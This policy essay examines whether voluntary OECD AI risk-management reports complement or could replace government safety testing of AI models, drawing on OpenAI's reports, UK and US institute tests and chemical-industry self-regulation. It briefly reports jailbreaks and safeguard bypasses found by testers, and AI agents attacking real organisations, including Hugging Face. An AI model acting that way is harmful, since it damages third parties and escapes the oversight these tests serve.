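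It is easier to check how similar the questions are. In June 2026, the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French non-profit, compared version 2.0 of the OECD's questions with the AI Act and the EU Code. It found that 80% of the questions cover topics that are also in the EU rules, and that 58% of those align strongly or partly with the EU requirements. *Bridging frameworks*, an OECD blog post that does not necessarily reflect the OECD's views, reports these figures. Together, they mean that a little under half of all the questions align at least partly with an EU requirement. For the rest, a company would need to adapt its EU material or write something new.

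The OECD's AI principles influenced both the G7's Code and many of the laws, including the AI Act, according to Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington. This shared influence helps explain the resemblance. Companies' voluntary practices also overlap with the EU rules. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared a draft of the EU's safety measures with what leading developers had already committed to do.

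CeSIA concludes that companies can reuse evidence they prepared for the EU when they fill in the OECD's form. This makes the OECD report less work but doesn't reduce the work of EU compliance, and the OECD report is still an extra form that the developer didn't have to fill in. A common format would remove work only if a regulator accepted it in place of its own.

No regulator appears to accept an OECD report as compliance with its own rules. The OECD states that taking part "does not constitute compliance with, or equivalence to, other frameworks". CeSIA's comparison is a non-profit's unofficial work and has no legal force. *Why your organisation should learn about HAIP*, on the European Commission's Futurium website, calls the framework a strategic complement to the AI Act, but it is a community post, not a Commission decision. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act treats an OECD report as a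 way to comply. SB 53 lets California accept compliance with suitable federal incident-reporting rules in place of its own, but it has no similar provision for OECD reports.

Regulators would find it hard to recognize the reports as they are, because nobody has checked the answers and the form was designed to suit companies as different as a transport operator and OpenAI. A regulator could more easily accept particular answers, such as the description of who approves a release, if the company faced the regulator's own penalties if they were false.

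### Companies outside the disclosure laws

If no regulator accepts the reports, a company that already complies with the AI Act and SB 53 may have little reason to write one. Its staff would mostly be rewording existing documents, or linking to them as Anthropic did. Hersey (2025) noticed in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* that organisations in the first round emphasised EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. If so, the reports partly show that companies are preparing to follow the law.

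This objection is mostly right for the largest developers. They might still report to show support for the G7's work, or because a customer likes having everything in one place, but outsiders would lose little if they stopped.

Most participants are not large developers, though, and probably no more than four or five of the 2026 reports came from companies that SB 53 covers. The others include many small firms, which have no system card for a frontier model and no published safety framework of the kind SB 53 requires. Some have duties under other parts of the AI Act, but these don't generally require them to publish an account of how the whole organisation manages AI. For many, the OECD report may be the only such account.

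Bogen and colleagues also point out that most documentation covers a particular dataset, model or system, while the OECD framework gives a "bird's-eye view" of the institution. A bank choosing a supplier may care less about one model's test scores than about whether the supplier has a working process for complaints, privacy and staff training. This argument is a weaker defence of the big developers' reports, because their safety frameworks also apply across the company, at least for severe risks.

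Small firms avoid duplication but still have to do the work of reporting. Alliancy's *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial* points out that large groups already have compliance teams and small ones usually don't. The OECD simplified version 2.0 partly for that reason. Firms that build on somebody else's model may also be unable to answer questions about training data or risk reduction, since their suppliers hold that information. One very small company in the 2026 group described how it checks which tools each AI product can reach and what the product could do without human involvement. A customer probably couldn't have found this anywhere else. But the new information in such reports is mostly about how organisations use AI, and very little concerns the models that the institutes test before release.

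## Do the reports and the tests strengthen each other?

Because the OECD reports and the institutes' tests cover different ground, they are at least weak complements. To be strong complements, each would have to make the other more useful. Company accounts and financial audits work this way. The auditor needs the accounts to know what to check, and investors trust the accounts more after the audit. Similarly, a report might help testers choose what to attack, and a test might show readers which parts of a report to believe. The argument that this happens with AI has four premises, and it needs all of them:

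1. Reports and tests concern different things.
2. Testers, or officials who see the test results, read the reports.
3. A test can confirm or contradict a statement in a report.
4. Reports are recent enough to bear on the model that an institute tests.

### Different subjects, with some common ground

Reports and tests cover different subjects, but they can be strong complements only if they overlap, with the company making claims about some of the same matters on which the institute gathers evidence. Without any overlap, they could be weak complements at most. Knowing how a company trains its staff, for example, doesn't help anyone build a better cyber range.

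Capability thresholds are one such matter. OpenAI's 2025 OECD report says that a model with "High" capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and that a model with "Critical" capability needs them before the company develops it further. Someone who knows about this promise can treat a high score on an institute's test as a reason to ask whether the safeguards exist. But the promise comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which anyone can read. The test and the framework therefore strengthen each other, while the OECD report adds little.

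The reports could help more with the safety of testing. In question 8 of the OECD's version 2.0, organisations indicate how they keep their tests secure. The options include limits on outbound internet access, human control over riskier test cases, and disabling or simulating a system's most consequential abilities. In July 2026, agents in UK AISI's tests acted against real people and organisations after the institute gave them open internet access. A survey of other testers' precautions might have helped the institute beforehand. But the first batch of 2026 reports only came out in October, and most of the organisations in it don't run tests this dangerous.

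### Who reads the reports

No institute is known to have used an OECD report to plan a test, interpret a result or question a developer. The closest known case is the closed meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, where members of Japan's AI Safety Institute heard Ema and colleagues present their research on the reports. Those officials knew the reports existed, but they may not have used them in their work.

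Companies write their reports partly for officials. *Feedback on a quiet revolution in AI transparency*, a post on the OECD's website, lists governments and regulators among the intended readers, along with international bodies, business partners, the general public and companies' own staff. Companies hope to gain officials' trust and to influence regulation. But nearly a year after the launch, Bogen and colleagues still thought developers needed to know more about whether and how policymakers might use their answers.

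Testers may not need the reports. For its work on biological misuse, UK AISI had extensive access to OpenAI's safeguards and internal guidance. A tester with that much access would learn very little from a public questionnaire and could ask the developer about anything unclear.

One reply is that this private access covered only the system under test, not the whole company. An official who received a worrying result could use the company's report to find out who approves releases, then ask what that person had done about it. That gives officials a good reason to read the reports, but it doesn't show that they do. Officials don't usually announce what they have read, so the lack of examples can't rule out occasional use. It is better evidence against regular use, because UK AISI publishes a good deal about how it tests models.

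The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has combined the two kinds of evidence to grade the largest developers on safety. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment because OpenAI has a broader set of evaluations and works with a range of outside testers. The institute has also sent companies its own questionnaire, so even this combined assessment did not rely on the OECD's.

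### Whether a test can prove a statement wrong

A statement such as "we red-team our models before release" is compatible with any test result. Even if an institute got past a model's safeguards in five minutes, the company could still have red-teamed it badly. But a single successful attack would refute a statement that a filter blocks every request of a certain kind, though failed attacks wouldn't prove it.

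Tests are therefore useful for refuting specific claims about a model or its safeguards, less useful for confirming them, and of little use for checking vague ones. Bogen and colleagues found that most claims in the first round of reports were vague.

One proposal is to ask companies for more detail, such as whether safety teams are independent of product teams, who makes the decision in high-risk situations, and whether the board has oversight. Better answers would be valuable, but testing a model still couldn't check them. To make reports easier to test, companies would have to say more specifically what their safeguards are supposed to stop and how often those safeguards succeed.

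The institute also needs access to the model. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to UK AISI, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Even after testing a model, an institute may keep any discrepancy with the company's report to itself, in which case the test makes the report more useful only to a few officials.

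### Old reports and new models

Organisations file reports at most once a year, but large developers release models much more often. OpenAI's April 2025 report lists system cards for models as recent as GPT-4.5 and o3-mini. By the end of August, OpenAI had released ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, the products the institutes had been testing.

This matters less for statements about a company's general habits, which probably change more slowly than its models. The OECD's rule on removing organisations that act out of line with their reports seems to make sense only if a report still applies after its publication date. It is therefore fair to compare a claim from April about how quickly a company fixes flaws with what it did in July.

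Bogen and colleagues suggest that companies update their reports when something major changes, such as a new use for a system, a large jump in its abilities or a serious incident, instead of on a fixed cycle. Institutes would probably want to test models at those times too, so reports and tests would be closer in time. The drawback is that a company like OpenAI, which was late with its second annual report, might have to report several times a year.

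### OpenAI's 2025 report and the tests that followed

OpenAI is the best case for a direct comparison because it published both a fairly full report, on 15 April 2025, and a detailed account of government testing, on 12 September. Most of the testing in that account took place from May to August. The comparison can show whether OpenAI's general claims fit particular events, but it isn't independent verification, because OpenAI wrote both documents and chose what to include.

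| OpenAI's claim in April | What OpenAI disclosed in September | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The US and UK institutes add a layer of validation | CAISI found flaws in a released product that OpenAI's own testing had missed | Supports it |
| Test findings often lead to new instructions, retraining or product safeguards | After UK AISI's reports, OpenAI trained its classifiers further, fixed product settings and changed how it enforced its policies | Supports it with real cases |
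| OpenAI promptly fixes vulnerabilities | It fixed the flaws CAISI reported within one business day | Supports it in one case |
| Classifiers, other automated tools and human reviewers detect harmful content | UK AISI got malicious content through without triggering moderation | Shows gaps, which OpenAI then worked to close |
| Real-time monitoring of agents tracks and enforces safe behaviour | CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent got past several AI-based protections and worked about half the time | Raises doubts without contradicting it |

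The tests add the most to the claim about acting on findings, because they show what it means in practice. OpenAI gave no specific case in its April report. In September, it explained that it had measured its monitoring system against a set of universal jailbreaks that UK AISI had discovered, and had improved the system as a result. It also built special configurations for further testing, based on what the institute had found so far.

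In the same April answer, OpenAI wrote that evaluations inform its decisions about whether to release a model. This claim is more important, but the tests provide no evidence for it. OpenAI's September account contains no example of a finding that delayed or stopped a launch, even though UK AISI's work continued through two launches. There may have been no finding serious enough to justify a delay, or OpenAI may have left such a case out.

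The claim about monitoring agents comes closest to being wrong, but OpenAI doesn't specify whether the protections CAISI got past were the monitoring it had described in April. OpenAI had also claimed only that it enforced safe behaviour, not that nobody could get around the enforcement. CAISI's result would have refuted a claim that no attack would succeed more than one time in ten.

Much of OpenAI's April report described internal practices that testers couldn't check by attacking ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI said it had a dedicated team for insider threats, gave staff access to unreleased model weights only if their roles required it, and had its security independently audited at least once a year. It also said that a group of senior leaders reviewed safety evaluations before major launches and that a board committee oversaw risk management.

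There is also no sign that the report helped the testers, who got much more detailed information directly from OpenAI. At most, the tests strengthened the report, and only for readers who found both documents.

The OECD did not require companies to update their answers after an outside test. The OECD could have asked for an extra submission, but its catalogue has no entry from OpenAI between April 2025 and 2 October 2026. For more than a year after OpenAI published the test results, the OECD's website still showed the company's report from before the tests. OpenAI also missed an opportunity, because the results were good evidence for some of its vaguest answers.

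Version 2.0 is a partial remedy. In question 15A, organisations indicate whether they publish summaries of red-teaming and other tests, and the OECD asks for links. A company could link to an account like OpenAI's, but it wouldn't have to do so before its next report, and it could choose which results to publish.

### Marking the audited parts of a report

Bogen and colleagues propose that reports should indicate which parts were independently audited, who audited them, when, and what the auditors found. Readers could then tell which statements have outside support and which rest only on the company's word.

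For example, OpenAI's security answer mentioned the company's annual audit, which covers how it handles vulnerabilities, but didn't name the auditor or give any findings. With those details, a customer could judge whether the auditor was competent and whether the audit covered the systems the customer cared about. The marking would reveal which checks had already taken place, but wouldn't verify anything itself. A named auditor could also object if a company misrepresented the auditor's work.

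This would cost a company little if it already pays for audits, and much more if it had to commission them. Bogen and colleagues give no estimate. Version 2.0 has an optional question about the staff time and annual expense of compliance, so the answers might eventually provide some figures.

A company could also ask outsiders to review its evidence without running their own tests. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes assessors who examined the company's methods and evidence and pointed out gaps that mattered for its decisions. OpenAI hopes to use this approach more widely where outsiders can't practically run an evaluation. Such a review would usually need less access than a full test, but the assessors would depend more on what the company showed them.

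Companies can leave a voluntary scheme if it demands too much. A firm with eight employees and no auditor might not want a report full of blanks published next to Microsoft's. Bogen and colleagues acknowledge that asking for too much detail may discourage participation, especially by smaller companies. They suggest a separate, lighter form for organisations that would struggle with the questions, so that the OECD wouldn't have to lower its expectations for everyone else. This seems a good answer for small firms, but it doesn't help with a large developer that can afford an audit and doesn't want to publish the findings.

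### A separate entry for each test

The OECD could replace its yes-or-no question about institutes with a short entry for each test, giving the institute, the model version and the dates. Readers would learn whether an institute had tested a particular model and whether it did so before release. If the institute published a matching list, anyone could check the entry without the OECD having to judge the substance of the report. Readers still wouldn't know whether the test went well or whether the company acted on the results.

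The survey behind Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) is a precedent. Companies listed the organisations that had tested a specified model and the kinds of risk each had covered, with "UK AISI: cyber-offense, bio-risk" as an example. They could also answer that outsiders had tested the model without naming them, or that no outsiders had tested it.

OpenAI's reply began with nearly the same sentences as its OECD report from three months earlier. The more precise question did get slightly more detail, since OpenAI added another private tester, Pattern Labs, and referred to the system card for o3, the model in question. Separate boxes for the model and the date would probably work better than a text field, because companies couldn't fill them with a general statement about partnerships.

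A company that keeps track of its testing agreements could complete these entries in minutes. An institute would need some staff time to maintain its list, and both sides would have to agree on what was confidential. They could avoid revealing an unreleased model by waiting until its launch to publish the entry.

Of the ways to connect reports with tests, this proposal offers the most for the least work, and it probably wouldn't drive many volunteers away. A transport operator or a school could mark the question "not applicable", since it hasn't built a model for an institute to test. The burden would fall on the four or five participants that make the most capable models. They might dislike publishing an entry that shows an institute received a model only after its release, but the OECD already asks them whether institutes are involved.

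### Audits under state law

American states are starting to legislate on audits. Illinois' SB 315 provides for audits of AI developers from 2028, and California has opted for a registry of auditors. An audit can check things that a model test can't, such as whether a company restricts access to its weights or follows its own procedure for approving a release. How much it verifies depends on which records the auditors can see and which staff they can question.

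A registry can help a company or a customer identify an auditor, but it can't show whether a developer's report is true. It would be most useful alongside the proposal from Bogen and colleagues, because readers could look up an auditor named in a report.

Audits take money and staff time, and a thorough one needs access to sensitive systems. The objection about volunteers doesn't apply to legally required audits, because companies can't avoid them by leaving a voluntary scheme. A developer that had to pay for an audit might still decide that the OECD report had become pointless. But it could also cite the audit in that report with very little extra work or expense, if it was free to disclose the results.

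### Evaluators inside the companies

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026) that AI companies should host evaluators from outside organisations. He committed Anthropic to doing so without waiting for others. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised that his company would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

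Evaluators who work inside a company could check the claims that were impossible to verify in the OpenAI comparison. They might see whether senior leaders read the test results before a launch, whether staff follow the security rules, and what happens when a safety team objects. They could also notice a change months before the company's next OECD report.

Evaluators working inside a company would add much less if they couldn't enter certain meetings or needed the company's permission to publish. Working closely with the company's staff for months may also make it harder to criticise them, particularly if the company pays for the work or can end the arrangement. An institute that tests a model from outside learns less about the company but can more easily publish an unwelcome result.

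A company hosting embedded evaluators would have to accommodate outsiders, protect its secrets and spend staff time answering questions. OpenAI and Anthropic have the resources for this, but most of the organisations that report to the OECD don't, so hosting evaluators would be a poor condition for taking part in the framework. The two companies' promise to host them is separate from the framework, so it puts no pressure on small firms to leave. The promise is also voluntary, and either company could withdraw it.

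### How likely companies are to leave

The OECD (2026) simplified the form in version 2.0 to attract more participants. The number of reports then rose, but France also promoted the framework during its G7 presidency, so the simpler form may not explain the whole increase. Many of the organisations that pledged to take part still didn't file a report, so an easy form isn't enough to make companies report.

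Some of the companies with the weakest safety records already stay out of the OECD's reporting framework. The Future of Life Institute gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral in its summer 2026 index, and none of the three appears by name in the OECD's catalogue. Stricter questions can't make these companies leave, since they never joined, but could make them harder to recruit. Staying out also didn't protect them from comparison, because the institute graded them without an OECD report.

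Governments could offset higher demands with a reward. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments in the HAIP Friends Group (57 countries) and large companies that use AI should consider how a meaningful report could count in a supplier's favour when they award contracts or funding. Developers hoping to sell to them would then have a reason to accept more checking. But the credit would have to depend on whether someone had checked the answers, because otherwise buyers would be rewarding even vague reports.

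## Could reports take the place of tests?

An official might use a company's report instead of a test because the report contains the facts the test would have produced. The official might also skip the test because they take the report as a sign that the company is responsible, even though it contains much less than a test would show. Regulators in other fields have accepted paperwork in this second way. Under Mexico's Clean Industry Program, according to Vidovic and Khanna (2011), firms certified as "clean" can effectively delay inspections and possible fines.

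### What a candid report could contain

A developer that answered every question fully and honestly could include the results of its own tests, so reports can in principle describe how a model behaves. But someone has to run the model to get those results, and the company can't report a weakness it hasn't found.

| What an official wants to know | Could a candid report supply it? |
|---|---|
| Who can stop a release | Yes |
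| How the company protects its model weights | Yes, though confirming the answer would take an audit |
| How often the company's own attacks got past its safeguards | Yes, if the company measured this |
| Whether an outsider's new attack would get past them | No, someone has to try it |
| Whether the model takes harmful actions that nobody requested | Only the kinds the company has looked for or noticed |
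| Whether a new version behaves like the old one | Only after someone has run the new version |

Outsiders often find something new. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities through its pre-deployment evaluations. According to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026), the US government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 days after its release in June 2026, after discovering that users could bypass its safeguards. An annual questionnaire couldn't have alerted officials that quickly, even if Anthropic had known about the weakness.

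### What developers know that testers don't

The best argument for relying on reports is that a developer knows its model much better than an outside tester does. Its staff have worked on the model for months, can study earlier versions, and can see how their colleagues use it every day. A government institute may have only a few days and a limited computing budget, and can easily miss an ability that the developer's engineers have known about for weeks.

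OpenAI's agreements with four outside evaluators in November 2026 give an idea of how large this advantage is, because they provide access that a tester who can only send requests to a finished model does not have. Depending on the evaluation, the evaluators can get saved versions of a model from different points in its training, source code, training data, monitoring systems, and conversations with the engineers responsible, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI describes this as some of the same material its own researchers use.

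Officials also have little reason to doubt a company that reports bad news about its own product. If a developer announces that its model can break into corporate networks, the government can start warning network operators without waiting for an institute to confirm it. This reasoning has limits, because a company can also attract customers by claiming that its model is dangerously capable.

Reassuring claims are harder to accept without a check. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposes that the risk reports it wants the law to require should let readers reach a similar conclusion about the overall level of risk to the one they would reach with all the developer's information. A report that met this demanding standard could replace a good deal of testing. But only someone who had seen the developer's information could tell whether the report met it, so Anthropic wants an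 outside evaluator to read the unredacted version and examine the models.

The OECD reports describe company practice in general terms, so they are much further from replacing a test. The developer's greater knowledge is a good reason for an institute to question the developer closely before and during a test, but not to accept a questionnaire instead of testing.

### How reporting could weaken oversight

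Some people worry that a report could do harm even if no official mistakes it for a test. They start from the premise that governments test models, or pass laws requiring tests, only under pressure. This is plausible, since testing costs money and irritates companies that governments want to attract. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* that President Trump postponed an order on AI oversight in May 2026 because he was concerned it could weaken America's technological lead. He signed an order less than two weeks later.

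The next premise is that published reports relieve some of that pressure. A minister facing questions about AI could point to a G7 scheme, an OECD website and a list of well-known companies, and most listeners wouldn't know that the OECD doesn't verify the companies' answers. This is currently the weakest premise, because few people have heard of the scheme, and it can't do much to calm voters who haven't. It could have more influence on officials who negotiate with AI companies and know the G7's work well.

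The argument also holds only if the pressure would otherwise have led to something better. A weak report takes nothing away if the government would never have paid for testing, but the loss could be large if a parliament was close to requiring tests and dropped the idea because companies were already reporting.

This can happen without anyone lying. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000), a study of the chemical industry, describes how a common standard can act as a "smoke screen". Without one, companies would respond to criticism in different ways, and outsiders could use the differences to identify the bad ones. Once they all adopt the same code, they look alike. After an accident, a careless company can also cite its membership as proof that it followed accepted practice. On version 2.0 of the OECD's form, a careful developer and a careless one could tick many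 of the same boxes.

### How reporting could prepare the way for rules

The opposing view is that voluntary reporting gets companies used to practices that a law can later require. To write a report each year, a company has to put someone in charge of it, keep records and agree on what its terms mean. A legislator who wants to make reporting compulsory can then answer complaints about the burden by pointing out that companies already do it.

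Anthropic's response to California's SB 53 is a good example of voluntary practice turning into legal compliance. Anthropic says much of the compliance framework it published in December 2025 developed from practices it had followed for years, including the Responsible Scaling Policy it has had since 2023. But those practices came from the company's own policy, which is older than the OECD's questionnaire. The example therefore supports the general argument but doesn't show that the OECD's scheme had this effect.

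Voluntary promises can also gain some legal weight without a new statute. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), advises companies that such commitments can gradually shape expectations of reasonable conduct, even for companies that never made them. The advice concerns a White House accord from September 2026, but the G7's Code could have the same effect.

Reporting could build useful habits in companies while reducing the pressure on governments to legislate. Whether it helps overall would depend on what governments do once companies have those habits. If governments never legislate, the public is left with voluntary reports that companies can stop writing.

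### What governments did in 2026

No government is known to have cited the OECD framework, or a company's report under it, as a reason to skip a test or drop a law. This is only weak evidence that reports have not taken the place of tests, and governments' actions are more informative.

Governments asked for more tests in 2026 even as companies filed 35 new OECD reports, which suggests that the reports weren't replacing tests. Trump's June order opened a second American route to testing, and UK AISI began working with Microsoft. State governments kept up their scrutiny too. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro.

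This record is evidence against reports having replaced tests on a large scale, but it can't rule out a small effect. Models became much better at hacking during the year, and some of them attacked real organisations. Those events could have increased demand for testing by more than the reports reduced it.

Where governments did less, the known reasons were unrelated to disclosure. Trump's hesitation in May was about competitiveness, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri link the 17-day interruption of British access to new models that autumn to a White House request. The US Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 30 June, less than three weeks after imposing them. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the administration's approach as volatile, which is a different problem from company reports making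 officials complacent.

Members of the public may have to use reports in place of tests even when officials don't. On 9 September 2026, a coalition of advocates asked Trump to publish the voluntary framework behind his June order. In a letter released by the American advocacy group ARI (2026), they objected to a confidential process for reviewing the most advanced models. While a government keeps its methods and results secret, people outside it have to judge a model largely from what the developer publishes, however much testing the government does.

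### Evidence from the chemical industry

Chemical companies have a longer record of voluntary codes. In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required them to have programmes for reducing pollution, but not to reduce it by any particular amount.

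Members assessed their own progress every year and sent the results, signed by the chief executive, to the association. No third party had to check them. One board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". By the time King and Lenox studied the programme, the association had never expelled a company for failing to meet the requirements.

King and Lenox could measure the results because American law required factories to report their toxic emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency. They used data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. Between 130 and 160 firms took part in Responsible Care at any one time and owned about a third of the facilities.

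Adding up kilograms of pollution would have been misleading, because some chemicals are far more dangerous than others and big factories emit more than small ones. The researchers therefore weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. For each facility they calculated relative emissions as

RE = E − E*

where E is the facility's weighted emissions and E* is the amount they would expect from a facility of its size, in its sector, in that year. A positive score means that a facility is dirtier than its peers. They averaged the scores across each firm's facilities, giving larger ones more weight, and tracked how the firm's score changed from year to year.

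Firms with worse scores were more likely to be members. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members, and in the simpler statistical models they improved more slowly. The difference wasn't statistically significant in models that controlled for permanent differences between firms, but those models can detect an effect only from firms that joined or left during the period, and few did. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about claiming that Responsible Care made its members worse, but more confident that it didn't make them better.

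Later studies found mixed results. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) used data on 3,278 plants up to 2001 and a method designed to correct for the fact that firms choose whether to join. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership reduced accidents by 69.3%, or about three a year for every 100 plants. With a different method, the reduction was only 0.66 a year for every 100 plants, so its size is uncertain. Rules about procedures may have helped to prevent explosions and spills without reducing routine pollution.

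The industry eventually added third-party verification and a system for disciplining members. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that it did so in response to his and Lenox's findings, and that his later research suggested the changes had helped. Third-party certification became mandatory in 2005, but *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions in data from 821 plants up to 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no statistically significant effect on accidents.

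One possible explanation is that a company can pass a check on its procedures without polluting any less. If so, audits of AI companies' reports would have the same problem. An auditor could confirm that a developer has a red-teaming programme even if its model is still easy to misuse.

The comparison with AI has several limits. Responsible Care members had to adopt the codes, whereas companies that report to the OECD mainly describe what they do. The OECD's reports are public, so journalists and competitors can read them. The pattern of membership also looks different, since several of the AI companies with the worst safety grades have stayed out of the OECD's scheme. King and Lenox measured pollution, not how closely the government watched the polluters. Their results are a good reason not to treat membership as proof of good conduct, but they don't show that any official treated it that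 way.

Researchers could discover the problem only because the law gave them emissions data that didn't depend on Responsible Care. Published government tests are probably the nearest equivalent for AI. King and Lenox concluded that a voluntary scheme may need penalties administered by "informed outsiders", and they contrasted chemicals with nuclear power. In the nuclear industry, self-assessment led to government checks instead of replacing them. The industry's own association twice passed its assessment of a member to the government regulator, which could then inspect for itself, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

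### The OECD's purpose and Anthropic's proposal

The OECD doesn't present its framework as an alternative to testing. Its stated purpose, which Bogen and colleagues quote, is to "facilitate transparency and comparability of risk mitigation measures" and to help spread good practices. Bogen and colleagues think public reporting alone is unlikely to make companies manage risks thoroughly. The G7's talk of monitoring is more likely to mislead, since someone who believes the OECD monitors AI companies might see less need for anyone else to do so.

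Anthropic has gone further than the OECD in stating the limits of disclosure. Its earlier proposal, *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, concentrated on published documents and a ban on lying about compliance. By June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company had concluded that AI was progressing so fast that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient" and governments needed a more substantial role. It was referring to state laws that require disclosure, so the point applies even more strongly to a voluntary questionnaire.

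Under the framework that Anthropic published that month, the largest developers would have to test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. Each developer would publish a risk report at least every six months. At least one independent evaluator would examine the models, question the company, and publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the report's main claims.

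Anthropic also sets out options for enforcement. Under one, a government agency could prohibit a developer from releasing further models if the evaluator hadn't had enough time or access to do the job properly, even if the developer's report was complete and well written. Anthropic suggests that government evaluators could eventually replace private ones, but someone outside the company would still examine the models.

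Anthropic had its own reasons for publishing the proposal when it did. It was preparing to sell shares to the public and was fighting the Pentagon in court, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The rules would apply only to Anthropic and a handful of competitors. Still, Anthropic already publishes a great deal and would benefit if governments accepted disclosure as enough, so its statement that they shouldn't is worth taking seriously.

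### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and stop them from hacking other systems;
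- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the findings and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

The accord is a stronger commitment than an OECD report because each company has to let an outsider assess its controls. But Basu, in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signatories didn't agree on a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. A company could therefore look for a lenient evaluator, which Anthropic had warned about in June as "evaluator shopping".

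Both sides of the argument about voluntary commitments can find support in the accord. Trump could use it as a reason not to seek a law, since the leading developers have already promised to arrange their own checks. But the signatories also accepted that, as the technology evolves, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws ..." (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

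The accord has had at least one visible result. When OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, METR and two other evaluators, it said the agreements supported its commitments under the accord. The announcement came after California had sued OpenAI, and ITPro attributes the move partly to political pressure. The voluntary promise may have influenced OpenAI, but the company was also facing a government that hadn't considered promises sufficient.

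## Claude Mythos 5.1 and the British institute, September to October 2026

Officials are most likely to rely on a company's own documents when they can't have its model tested. British officials were in that position for several weeks in autumn 2026, after Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to UK AISI.

The institute had good reason to expect access to the model. In April it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos Preview for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Quartz reports that the institute also red-teamed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before Anthropic launched them in June. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was "one of only a handful of organisations" with early access to both models, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

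By then, Anthropic had suspended both models for everyone because the US government had barred foreign nationals from using them. The government lifted the restrictions at the end of the month, after Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered the government more early access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

### What happened, and who confirmed it

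Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. They are the same model with different safeguards, as the company explains in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026). Fable 5.1 is generally available, while Anthropic limits Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

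By 9 September the Financial Times (FT) had reported that UK AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before its release, although comparable American organisations did. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the newspaper said this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. The FT also reported that British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies.

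The Cabinet Office neither disputed the story nor criticised Anthropic. A spokesperson told ITPro that UK AISI still worked closely with the company, and that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it. OpenAI began that release on 3 September, two days after Mythos 5.1 came out. Of the two companies' flagship models released that week, the institute had early access only to OpenAI's.

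UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, later confirmed the main fact on the record in a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes the letter as saying Anthropic had made clear at the time of release that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". If so, Anthropic had not singled out the British institute.

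Anthropic's launch announcement is consistent with the letter. The company wrote that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was coordinating with the US government to expand access at home and abroad "as quickly as possible", according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. That statement doesn't explain why a government institute that had tested the previous versions couldn't have the model. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic didn't give UK AISI a reason either, according to a copy of its story on NDTV Profit.

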